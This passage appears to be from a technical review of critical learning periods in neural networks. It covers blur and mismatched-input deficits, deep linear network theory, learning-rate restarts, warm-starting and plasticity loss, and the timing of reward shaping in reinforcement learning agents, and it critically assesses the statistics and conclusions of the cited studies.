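In another deficit, both halves of the input were sharp but came from different pictures. This resembles a squint, in which both eyes work but do not point at the same thing. The correct answer was the label of one of the two pictures, chosen at random. After long training with this deficit, nearly every unit responded to only one half. Accuracy fell again, but less than after the blur.

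Combining inputs matters more in video, where a single frame may not show which way something is moving. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, a different type of network, to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a clip. For 20 of the 120 training epochs, they took the two frames from unrelated clips. Doing this early in training lowered final accuracy by up to 20%.

If competition causes the damage, a task that makes the network use the inputs together should prevent it. The researchers hid three quarters of the patches in the two frames and trained the network to reconstruct them, which it could do partly by using one frame to fill in the other. They then trained it to recognise actions. Mismatched frames did little harm, whenever they appeared during reconstruction training. This supports their explanation, but a network with an early deficit also had longer to recover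 than in the original experiment. Reconstruction training lasted 800 epochs, 200 of them with mismatched frames, which left some 600 for recovery, compared with about 100 in the original.

### A network simple enough to solve

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies networks whose layers only multiply and add, to find out what a critical period requires. Several such layers can compute only what a single layer can, but they learn differently because the change in each layer's weights depends on the weights in the other layers.

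The researchers first studied a network with two pathways, a and b, whose outputs are added together. The task can be broken down into independent patterns, known as modes, each with a target strength s. Each pathway supplies some part of that strength, K_a or K_b, and the error that remains is s − K_a − K_b. In a pathway with D layers, let p be the weight for the mode in the last layer and q its weight in each of the others. The pathway's contribution is then pq^(D−1), and under idealised starting conditions its weights change as follows:

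τ dp/dt = q^(D−1) (s − K_a − K_b)

τ dq/dt = q^(D−2) p (s − K_a − K_b)

The constant τ sets the speed of learning. Both equations contain the remaining error, so both pathways stop learning once together they fit the target. When D is 2 or more, each equation also contains its pathway's weights, so a pathway with small weights learns slowly even if a large error remains.

A case with a target strength of 1 and two layers in each pathway can be solved by hand. Suppose that all four weights start at 0.1, so that each pathway contributes 0.01. Weights in the same pathway that start equal stay equal, and each contribution K then follows

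τ dK/dt = 2K (1 − K_a − K_b)

Both contributions grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio stays constant. Without a disturbance, each pathway ends up contributing 0.5.

Now suppose that pathway b cannot learn until pathway a has reached 0.98. At that point b contributes 0.01, and the remaining error is 0.01. The ratio between the contributions stays at 98 to 1 when b starts learning again, so they end at about 0.99 and 0.0101, and b gains only 0.0001. If the block starts later, when both pathways have already reached 0.49, a can take up at most the remaining 0.02, and the final division is at worst 0.51 to 0.49.

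Pathway b can still learn. If an experimenter removed pathway a at the end, the error would jump to almost 1, and b would grow until it fitted the target by itself.

Depth is not essential to this result, because a pathway with a single layer would also find almost no error left after so long a block. What depth does is magnify a small head start. Suppose that the block ends when a has reached only 0.1 and b is still at 0.01, which leaves an error of 0.89. With equal weights within each pathway, the equations give these final contributions:

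| Layers in each pathway | Pathway a | Pathway b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.023 |

Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 2 to 13 layers. They also trained a full linear network with four layers in each pathway, at a constant learning rate, and blocked one pathway from learning for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every mode. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest modes, which the network had not yet learned. When it began at epoch 750, it had almost no effect.

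The middle result follows from the order in which such networks learn. In a single pathway with two layers, a mode reaches half its target strength after a time of (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1), where s is its target strength and a₀ is its starting strength. If a₀ is 0.01, that takes about 0.75τ for a mode of strength 4 and 2.3τ for a mode of strength 1. A disturbance between those times comes too late to affect the strong mode much but early enough to affect the weak one. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of how the order of training examples affects learning, similarly argues that, in networks generally, each feature has its own critical period while the network is forming it, even if this is midway through training.

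Another simulation reproduced an experiment in which R. W. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged area had served. In the simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway b for 200 epochs and permanently removed one mode from pathway a. Pathway b could still learn after the block ended, but it learned only the missing mode, because pathway a had left no error to correct in the others.

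In the simulations without this damage, the network as a whole still learned the correct outputs. The block changed which pathway the network relied on, but not how well it performed. If a critical period is defined as a lasting *loss*, these simulations show one only if no longer relying equally on both pathways counts as a loss. This unequal reliance would matter in practice if the favoured input later failed.

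### When a first task harms a second

Kleinman and colleagues used another linear model to study lasting losses in performance. The task was matrix completion, in which a network predicts the missing numbers in a 100 × 100 table from the ones it is given. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure, such as low rank. A table's rank is the number of modes needed to build it. The researchers trained networks on one table, then switched to another and continued for 30,000 epochs at a constant learning rate.

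A network with several layers and small starting weights tends to find a solution of low rank. If it sees the whole table, the strength σ of each mode changes at the rate

τ dσ/dt = D σ^(2 − 2/D) (s − σ)

where D is the number of layers. For D of 2 or more, a mode that starts near zero grows slowly, so the network builds up the strongest modes first and can often fit the numbers it sees before weaker, unnecessary modes develop.

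Training on another table first can remove this advantage. When the first table had rank 10 and the second had rank 5, long training on the first made a three-layer network worse at predicting the missing numbers in the second. The extra modes were already large, and the network kept using them to fit the new numbers. If the switch came before the network had learned many modes, the network still found a good solution. Training first on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.

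The harm also depended on how much of the second table the network was trained on. It was clear with 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers and absent with 3,000 or 4,000. When there are few numbers, many different tables fit them, so a network can reach zero error while retaining modes from its first task. Further training on the same numbers then changes nothing because there is no error left to correct. With more numbers, the old modes cause errors on the training data, and training removes them.

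The first task harmed deeper networks more and did not harm single-layer networks at all. But single-layer networks never adjust their predictions for numbers they have not seen, so the lack of harm does not show that they are robust. Even without a first task, their error was 0.795, compared with 0.053 for two layers and 0.0001 for three.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on depth and on the structure of the data. The evidence is good for matrix completion, where the loss in performance appears without nonlinear units or a falling learning rate, and the equations explain why it persists. It is less certain that the same mechanism operates in image networks. In their 2022 paper, they found that a two-layer linear network with one input disabled learned poorly at first but eventually reached the best solution, and they attributed the permanent losses in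 ordinary networks to nonlinearity. The matrix results suggest that a network may instead fail to recover because it has too little later data to reveal the errors in its first solution. If this explains the damage from blurred images, adding new sharp pictures should repair more of it than training longer on the old ones.

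## The view that the learning-rate schedule produces the effect

Training on sharp pictures may fail to repair the damage from blur because the learning-rate schedule has by then made every weight update very small. In the main blur experiments, the learning rate falls each epoch and does not rise again when the blur ends. If this is the cause, the damage should shrink or disappear under a different schedule.

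### How much learning the schedule leaves

Achille and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a rate that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 3% an epoch. After t epochs the rate is

η(t) = 0.1 × 0.97ᵗ

Adding up the rates over the 160 sharp epochs that follow a blur of t epochs gives

S(t) = η(t) × (1 − 0.97¹⁶⁰) / 0.03 ≈ 33.1 η(t)

This sum is a rough measure of how far later training can move the weights, if the gradients are of similar size.

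| Epoch at which blur ends | Learning rate at that epoch | Sum of rates over 160 sharp epochs | How many times smaller than without blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 0.1 | 3.31 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 21 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 71 |

The networks all trained on sharp images for the same number of epochs, but some had less opportunity to learn from them. Extra epochs would hardly have helped, because the learning rates of the first 160 epochs add up to more than 99% of the total for an endless run. Achille and colleagues write that the impairment lasts however long training continues, but under this schedule a network that still had a lot to learn at epoch 100 might never catch up, whatever the reason it had fallen behind.

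The schedule could also explain the peak in sensitivity near epoch 30. All-CNN started at a learning rate of 0.05. After a 40-epoch blur that begins at epoch 0, training on sharp pictures starts at a rate of 0.015. If the blur begins at epoch 30, the rate afterwards is only 0.006, so the damage is harder to undo. Much later in training, the updates may be too small for blur to do much damage.

### Restarting the learning rate

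The calculation shows only that the schedule could cause the loss. To test whether it does, Pawlak repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with the original batch size, schedule and weight decay, but replaced the original blur with a pixelation filter at strength 9, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. The loss appeared as before. Returning the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch to sharp pictures removed most of it.

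Restarting the learning rate at a higher value led to better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs made the loss worse, because it lowered the rate from the 0.054 or 0.030 that the schedule would have reached by then. This is good evidence that the learning rate after the blur affects how much a network recovers.

Pawlak writes in the abstract that the loss "can be avoided", but this overstates the result for blur, where a small gap remained. In the caption to the main figure, Pawlak describes the gap as almost closed. After a full restart, the blurred network learns from sharp pictures with the same learning rates as an undisturbed one, so the schedule does not easily explain the remaining gap. A higher learning rate or a second restart might still remove it.

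Raising the rate can do more than speed up learning, because it also makes some solutions unstable. Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w ← (1 − ηh)w

Near a minimum with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves closer to the minimum at each step if ηh is below 2 and farther away if it is above 2. At a rate of 0.001, it can settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 2,000, but at 0.1 the limit is 20. Restarting the schedule at a high rate can therefore push a network out of a narrow minimum that it would never leave at a low rate. Pawlak suggests that low rates trap networks in such narrow regions, but did not measure the curvature.

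Smaller batches make updates noisier, which also makes it easier to leave a narrow minimum. Halving the batch size has roughly the same effect on this noise as doubling the learning rate, and under the original schedule the rate takes about 23 epochs to halve. On this view, halving the batch size should delay the end of the critical period by about 23 epochs. *Epoch-wise critical periods and singular learning theory* reports a replication in which it delayed the bend in the accuracy curve by somewhere between 20 and 80 epochs. If that replication kept the original schedule, the result is compatible with this explanation but too imprecise to support it strongly.

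### What the fixed-rate experiments rule out

Achille and colleagues also found a critical period in All-CNN when they trained it at a fixed rate of 0.001, so a falling schedule is not the only possible cause. But the low rate could still be responsible. Summed over 160 epochs, a rate of 0.001 comes to 0.16, about the same as the sum of the rates remaining for ResNet-18 after 100 blurred epochs under the falling schedule. Pawlak replies that a low fixed rate can itself trap a network. Golatkar and colleagues found their own test at this rate inconclusive. They suggested that a better-tuned constant rate might reach normal accuracy and still show critical periods, which would be a stronger test.

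Kleinman and colleagues found similar effects in their two-input network at a fixed learning rate of 0.0005, and with several starting rates. The fixed rate was even lower than in the All-CNN experiment, so the fixed-rate result is open to the same objection.

Even a constant learning rate does not guarantee constant step sizes. Because batch normalisation makes the output insensitive to the scale of the weights w that feed into a normalised layer, the loss is flat in the direction of w, and the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of plain gradient descent gives

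‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

The weights therefore keep growing unless something such as weight decay shrinks them. Doubling their size halves the gradient, so each step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. For this reason, Golatkar and colleagues also tracked an effective learning rate, η/‖w‖².

The fully connected network that Achille and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had batch normalisation in every hidden layer and no weight decay, so its effective learning rate in those layers must have fallen even though the nominal rate stayed at 0.005. It is unclear how far it fell, but the experiment did not fully exclude a decline in step size, as it was meant to.

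The linear networks of Kleinman and colleagues avoid this problem because they were trained at a constant learning rate. Blocking one pathway early in training and starting with an unsuitable task both still had lasting effects. The experiments did not test whether raising the rate later would remove those effects.

### Different damage under the same schedule

The schedule cannot explain why some deficits do lasting harm and others do not. Upside-down pictures and swapped labels had almost no lasting effect in the original experiments, although the learning rate fell just as it did with blur. Pawlak extended the comparison to 17 standard kinds of image corruption, all at strength 5 and under the falling schedule:

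| Lasting loss of accuracy | Corruptions during early training |
|---|---|
| None measurable | brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Below 2 percentage points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost and snow; impulse noise |
| Above 2 percentage points | pixelation, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

Changes in brightness act as a mild form of data augmentation, and at a fixed rate they even slightly improved the final result.

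Pawlak also varied the strength of pixelation, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. Stronger corruption generally did more lasting harm, but the ranking of the three depended on strength. After 140 epochs of training on corrupted images, noise was the most harmful at strength 5 and the least harmful at strength 9. Pawlak's explanation is that heavy blur and pixelation remove medium and fine detail, which restricts the network to coarse features that are hard to replace. Very strong noise leaves so little of the picture that it resembles the pure-noise deficit, which also did less harm than blur in the original experiments.

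In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted only the pictures from one, two or five of the ten classes. Overall accuracy could remain high, but the networks made more mistakes involving the affected classes. When five classes were affected, the networks often confused them with the five clean classes, while confusion among the clean classes did not increase. One possible reason is that the networks had learned to use corruption as a clue to the label, associating sharp pictures with the clean classes, and so tended to make mistakes once every picture was sharp.

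Pawlak concludes that restarting the learning rate works less well for such deficits. However, the published comparison is between networks trained with and without the deficit, so it does not show what a restart would do.

### Warm-starting

Early training can do lasting harm even when the images are intact. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied the common situation in which data arrive in stages, as on a website whose users upload new images every day. Training a new network each time seems wasteful, so an engineer might warm-start, which means continuing from the previous network's weights.

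Ash and Adams split the training pictures at random into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together, and compared it with a new network trained on both halves from the start. Both networks learned to fit the training pictures, but the warm-started one usually did worse on new pictures. These are the test accuracies with the Adam training method:

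| Network | CIFAR-10: new | CIFAR-10: warm-started | CIFAR-100: new | CIFAR-100: warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 74.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and no poor minima to get stuck in, lost little. The effect also depended on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNet-18 lost only 0.1 points with Adam.

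These networks trained at a constant rate of 0.001, so a falling schedule cannot explain the losses. But the rate was again low, and the networks' accuracy was far below what they can reach. With plain gradient descent, the ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached only 56.2% on CIFAR-10, whereas Golatkar and colleagues reached about 95% with a high starting rate and data augmentation. Ash and Adams also tried rates of up to 0.1 and smaller batches. Some warm-started networks then did as well as those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train.

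*A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the loss with four training methods, each at a constant learning rate. With Adam, 5 to 10 epochs on half the data were enough to cause a loss, before the network had learned all its training pictures. The loss also occurred in wider and deeper networks. Adding the data in more stages made it worse, especially when the stages contained different mixtures of classes.

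To explain the loss, Berariu and colleagues suggest that training has two phases. In the first, large and noisy updates move a network between regions of the loss surface until it reaches a minimum wide enough to hold it, and in the second it settles into that minimum. A warm-started network has already learned to ignore many irrelevant details, such as background patterns, that would otherwise make its updates noisy, so it explores less when the new data arrive and may settle in a narrower minimum.

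The researchers tested this by making the learning rate ten times larger in the second stage, which greatly reduced the accuracy loss. They suggest that some loss remained because a high constant rate prevents a network from settling. Pawlak's restart uses a high rate that later declines, and it completely removed the accuracy loss from warm-starting. In that experiment, the network first trained on only 1,000 pictures, 2% of the dataset, and without a restart it lost more accuracy than the networks first trained on blurred pictures.

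The complete recovery is less surprising if an epoch in the first stage meant one pass through those 1,000 pictures. With batches of 128, such an epoch has only 8 updates, compared with 391 for the full dataset. The schedule would have cut the rate to 0.0048 after 100 epochs, which is only about 800 updates. Much of the loss would then come from cutting the rate before the network had learned much.

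Pawlak treats warm-starting as another kind of deficit, but it may affect different parts of a network than blur does. Berariu and colleagues could fully restore a warm-started ResNet-18 only by reinitialising all but its first one or two blocks of layers. After long training on blurred images, even the first-layer filters in All-CNN lacked fine detail, so reinitialising only the later layers would probably not be enough.

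### Recovery and relearning

If a restarted network matches a new one, the later training may have repaired its early solution or overwritten it. Ash and Adams found signs of overwriting. In the warm-started networks that performed well, the final weights had little correlation with the weights at the start of the second stage. These networks could still learn, but they had largely lost the benefit of the earlier training.

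Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested restarts in convolutional networks trained on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole dataset for another 70. After each update they scaled the weights back to their original size, so that weight growth could not lower the effective learning rate. With a restart at the beginning of the second stage, all three groups reached the same final accuracy.

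Without control of the weights, a restart helped less and changed the networks' internal features less. Pawlak's networks recovered fully from warm-starting without such control, perhaps because weight decay kept their weights small. Lyle and colleagues also found that a program could detect sudden changes in the loss and trigger the restart when new data arrived. They regard critical periods and warm-starting as versions of the same problem, but did not test blur.

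The same researchers showed that a network can still change late in training. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of the possible sums. It quickly memorised these but failed on the others. Even after several hundred thousand updates at a lower learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 made it learn the general rule, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

A remedy that improves a warm-started network may not have restored its plasticity, because the same remedy might help any network. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) illustrates this with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 points in warm-started networks and by 10.1 points in new ones, so the difference between them barely changed. Lyle and colleagues avoided this problem by also applying the restart to the networks that had all the data from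 the start.

How well other remedies work depends on the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on the weights made most small warm-started networks more accurate than new ones but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger network. Partly reinitialising the weights worked well in VGG-16 but helped the smaller networks only slightly.

Researchers also disagree about whether introducing new data gradually prevents the loss. Berariu and colleagues gradually increased the chance of drawing pictures from the full dataset, but still found a loss after a short period of biased sampling. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

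Ash and Adams found a way to restore accuracy without giving up all the benefit of earlier training. Before each new stage, their "shrink and perturb" method changes every weight θ to

θ ← λθ + ε

where λ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small random number. Before this change, a warm-started network is already confident about its old pictures, so the new ones produce much larger gradients. Shrinking the weights reduces that confidence and makes the gradients more equal. In a simple network with three layers and no bias terms or normalisation, setting λ to 0.6 multiplies the scores for all labels by 0.6³, or about 0.22. The highest-scoring label stays the same, but the network becomes less certain of it.

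When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, ResNet-18 networks with λ at 0.6 were as accurate as networks trained from scratch at every stage, and they trained much faster. At least after warm-starting, a network can recover without relearning everything.

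## The view that reinforcement learning agents have a critical period for guidance

The blur and warm-starting experiments spoil or restrict a network's early data and look for a lasting drop in performance. Most researchers who describe critical periods in reinforcement learning agents instead study the timing of guidance, by changing the reward partway through training and varying when the change comes. In several of these experiments, agents did best when the change came neither at the very start nor late in training, and the researchers call this time a critical period.

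There are good reasons for the timing of guidance to matter. An agent that receives reward only at the goal (sparse reward) may wander for a long time before it gets any. Rewarding progress towards the goal as well (dense reward) lets the agent start learning much sooner, but it may then pursue the nearest reward and leave most of its environment unexplored. If the extra reward comes late, the agent may already have settled on a poor strategy that rarely takes it to the places where it could collect that reward.

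In a 2021 experiment, a simulated toddler first learned from sparse reward alone for 1 to 4 million frames, then received 2 million frames of guidance. *On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* cites this experiment as evidence that agents have critical periods. The evidence was weak, since most conditions had a single seed and timing made no clear difference when the guidance consisted of demonstrations. For agents with vision but no sound, guidance worked badly even when it started earliest.

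### A penalty for wasted movement

In *A Critical Period for Robust Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Action*, de Kleijn, Sen and Kachergis (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to touch targets that appeared at random in one of four places. The reward for a touch started at 1 and fell by 0.5% with every step the arm took, to a minimum of 0.7, and the next target appeared 250 steps later. When people do a similar task with a computer mouse and cannot predict the next target, they learn to wait at a point equally far from all of them. The researchers wanted to know when an agent would learn to do the same.

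An arm that receives reward only for touching targets can succeed by swinging wildly. The researchers therefore added a penalty of 0.001 times the distance the hand moved in each step. They introduced the penalty at the start of training or after 400,000, 800,000 or 2 million steps. They trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They then compared the agents between steps 5 million and 6 million.

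Agents penalised from step 400,000 or 800,000 earned significantly more reward than those penalised from the start or from step 2 million. They touched a target after 5.4 and 5.1 steps on average, respectively, against 8.5 for agents penalised from step 2 million. Rewards and response times varied most among agents penalised from the start. The standard deviation of their rewards was 0.30, compared with 0.06 for agents penalised from step 400,000 and 0.04 for those penalised from step 800,000.

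De Kleijn and colleagues interpret these results to mean that an agent needs a brief "childhood" in which it can explore without a penalty. If the penalty comes too early, the agent does not explore enough to learn to reach the targets, and if it comes too late, the agent's behavior is too fixed to adapt.

The averages combine two very different outcomes. The highest-scoring agents in the experiment, with scores of up to 0.720, had faced the penalty from the start. Others in that group hardly moved and scored about zero, as did some of those penalised from step 2 million. (The scale of the scores is unclear, because under the stated rules an agent that touched every target within five steps would collect about 15 points in a 4,000-step episode.) An early penalty therefore made success less likely but did not prevent it. The late-penalty agents that hardly moved had presumably given up a strategy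 that was earning reward, which fits poorly with the idea that late agents could not change.

The late group also had less time to adapt. By step 5 million, agents penalised from step 400,000 had trained with the penalty for 4.6 million steps, and those penalised from step 2 million for 3 million. The researchers judged that performance had stabilised by then, but did not give the late group extra training to see whether it would catch up.

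The experiment was also small, with five runs that each trained 20 copies of the arm in parallel for speed. If the copies in a run shared one network, as is usual with this software, each condition provides only five independent results. A comparison of two conditions then has at most 8 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the test. The paper reports 16.82 for one comparison, so the test seems to have counted several results from the same run as independent.

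The most striking statistics in the paper come from comparisons of variability. For each condition, the researchers split the results at random into two halves, computed the standard deviation of each half and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the resulting 200 standard deviations from each condition with a t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two means, s₁ and s₂ measure the spread around them, and n is 200. This gave values of t as high as 679, when 2 or 3 would normally count as significant. But all the halves come from the same few runs, and n depends only on how often the researchers split the data. Splitting it 10,000 times instead of 100 would make t about ten times larger without training any new agents. The paper also reports the same result, t(331) = 679.05, for two different measures, so at least one is probably a mistake. Agents penalised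 from the start may well have been more variable, but these tests greatly exaggerate how certain that is.

### Extra reward in stages

*On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* tested extra reward in ViZDoom, a research environment based on the first-person game *Doom*. The agent started in the middle of a room with four objects. It earned 10 points for walking to the one chosen as its goal and lost 1 point for walking to a wrong one. Stage 1 used only these rewards and small penalties for taking time. Stage 2 added 5 points for coming within 200 units of the goal, in a room 700 units wide. Stage 3 also subtracted 5 points for coming that close to a wrong object.

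Stage 2 began after 1, 2 or 3 million updates and always lasted for 2 million, so late guidance was not shorter guidance. Another group of agents had the full stage 3 reward throughout. The researchers used A3C, a training method in which several copies of the agent explore in parallel, and ran three trials of each schedule. On level 1 the objects stayed in fixed places while the wall textures changed. On level 2 the objects appeared in random places, and level 3 added changing textures and extra walls. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal:

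| Start of extra reward | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning (stage 3 throughout) | 90.7% | 0% | Failed |
| After 1 million updates | 100% | 57% | 90% |
| After 2 million updates | 100% | 78% | 83% |
| After 3 million updates | 92% | 0% | 78% |

The researchers identify the critical period as the time when the most successful agents were in stage 2. That was between 1 and 3 million updates on levels 1 and 3, and between 2 and 4 million on level 2.

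The clearest sign in any of these studies that guidance can come too late comes from level 2, where success fell from 78% to 0% when guidance started after 3 million updates instead of 2 million. Yet starting after 3 million updates still led to 78% success on level 3, which the researchers consider the hardest. One possible reason is that agents on level 3 had 37 steps to reach an object instead of 25, which may have helped them find the goal without guidance. Another is chance, because with three trials a single failed run can lower the average by up to 33 percentage points, more than the difference between 57% and 78%.

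Agents given extra reward from the beginning may have failed more because of the reward itself than because of its timing. Reaching the goal ends the episode. If an agent could collect the 5 points at every step near the goal, two steps there would earn as much as reaching it, and a longer stay would earn more. The paper does not make clear whether this was possible. The 90.7% success rate on level 1 suggests that the reward did not always encourage agents to linger. The stage 3 penalty could also have discouraged them from exploring a room where the objects kept moving.

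The paper also gives a formal definition of a critical period. Let t stand for a schedule, meaning a list of the times at which the reward changes. For each schedule, L(t) is the number of updates the agent needs before its policy is nearly as good as possible:

L(t) = min{i : |Vᵢ(s) − V*(s)| < ε for every state s}

Here Vᵢ(s) is the total reward that the policy can expect from state s after i updates, V*(s) is the same quantity for the best possible policy, and ε is a small tolerance. The critical period is the schedule that makes this number smallest:

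t* = argmin L(t)

Among any set of schedules that eventually succeed, at least one must be fastest, so a critical period exists under this definition even if a later start would slow the agent only slightly. The experiment also measured success rates for three schedules rather than L(t). The start of stage 3 always shifted with the start of stage 2, so the results cannot separate their effects.

### Potential-based shaping

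Extra reward can change which strategy is best, and then an experiment on timing also becomes an experiment on two different tasks. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, addressed this with potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. It starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. In this case the number is higher the closer the agent is to the goal:

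Φ(s) = d_max − d(s, goal)

where d is the distance to the goal and d_max is the greatest distance possible. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, as before, discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns one extra point and a step back costs one, so the agent gains nothing by walking to and fro.

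The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Let F₀, F₁ and so on be the extra rewards at successive steps. After T steps their discounted sum is

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and the best policy without the extra reward is still the best with it.

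In an episode that ends, the first term disappears only if the experimenter sets the potential of the final state to zero. Park and colleagues use a potential that is highest at the goal, so as written it also favours ending soon and close to the goal. This agrees with the aim of their tasks, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

Some of the rewards in their experiments also differ from the formula. In their ViZDoom tasks, the agent earns 5 points for coming within 100 units of the goal, but the guarantee covers this reward only if the agent loses a matching amount when it moves away again. In their mazes, built in the game *Minecraft*, the agent does lose the reward it earned for moving closer if it then moves away.

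### When to switch from sparse to dense reward

Park and colleagues trained agents on sparse reward, switched them to dense reward at one of three times, and compared them with agents that had only one kind of reward throughout. In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft. In CartPole-Reacher it moves a cart so that the end of a pole reaches a target, and in UR5-Reacher it controls a robot arm with six joints. In the mazes it has to find a goal from a first-person view. Each result comes from at least six trials. The percentages in brackets show how far through training the switch came, according to the paper's appendix.

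| Task | Earliest switch | Middle switch | Latest switch | Dense throughout | Sparse throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 138.7 (10%) | 63.4 (20%) | 168.9 (40%) | 139.7 | 142.5 |
| CartPole-Reacher | 3.2 (8%) | 14.6 (17%) | 5.3 (25%) | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| UR5-Reacher | 65.5 (4%) | 65.7 (8%) | 94.2 (12%) | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 69.7 (10%) | 77.2 (20%) | 75.4 (30%) | 69.5 | 57.8 |
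| Cross maze, goal 2 | 63.6 (10%) | 62.9 (20%) | 57.6 (30%) | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 23.0 (10%) | 21.9 (20%) | 25.8 (30%) | 18.9 | 17.5 |

In each of these tasks, at least one group that switched scored higher than both groups that did not. The result is most convincing for the robot arm, where the group that switched latest scored 94.2 (standard deviation 4.3), compared with 64.2 (standard deviation 13.0) for the group given dense reward throughout. The advantage is less certain in the other tasks, because the best of three noisy averages tends to be high by luck, and it is compared with a single average for each constant reward.

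The researchers conclude that the best time to switch lies within the first third of training, and they compare this with an early critical learning period in toddlers. But they tested almost no later switches. In an earlier version of the work, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Park, Kim and colleagues explain that they chose all the switch times from the first quarter of training because of research on early child development, so the best of those times was bound to be early. Among the tasks in the table, only one switch came after the first third, at 40% of training in LunarLander, and it led to the best score in that task.

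The latest switch was best in three of the six rows. For the robot arm, the latest switch came only 12% of the way through training, and the score had just risen sharply, so a switch at 20% or 50% might have worked even better. The second goal in the cross maze was the only case where the score fell each time the switch moved later, and the latest switch there had almost no advantage over dense reward throughout training.

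In LunarLander, the middle switch time gave the worst results, with an average score of 63.4 and a standard deviation of 160.6. Five trials scoring about 130 and one scoring about −260 would produce similar figures. A single failed landing policy can therefore make a switch time look bad, and a reliable curve would require more trials.

The reverse order, from dense to sparse reward, tests whether early guidance has a lasting effect. In UR5-Reacher, agents that switched after 4%, 8% or 12% of training all finished with a score of zero. In CartPole-Reacher, they scored between 0.4 and 1.6, below the 3.9 of agents with dense reward throughout. The early guidance may have been too brief for the agents to learn the task, so longer guidance could have a more lasting effect. But in these two tasks, performance depended on having dense reward later in training.

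The appendix adds a warehouse task, RWARE, in which the agent has to deliver shelves that users have requested and then return them. The first switch came after 1, 2 or 3 million of 7 million steps, and switching after 3 million worked best on all three levels. On the easiest level, agents that switched after 1 million steps stopped delivering shelves after step 4 million. Agents that had dense reward from the beginning did about as well as those that switched after 3 million. Guidance therefore worked when it began at the start or after 3 million steps, but not after 1 million, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it helped most in the middle of training. Results varied widely across the five trials, and the extra rewards, which were given for completing parts of the task, were not potential-based.

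Another experiment in the appendix is almost certainly the ViZDoom experiment published in 2022, not a replication of it, so it adds no independent support for the late failure on level 2. Both have the same three levels and start times, and their success rates are identical. The text mentions three trials and the caption five.

### Exploration and flat minima

Park and colleagues offer two connected explanations for the benefit of switching. Sparse reward gives the agent time to explore, and the later change to dense reward helps the policy network reach a flatter minimum of its loss. They measured how flat the minimum was with

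sharpness = max L(θ + ε) − L(θ), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.02

where θ is the list of weights and L the policy loss. The formula gives the largest rise in the loss that a small change in the weights can cause, so a low value means a flat minimum. The researchers state that only agents that switched from sparse to dense reward reached such minima.

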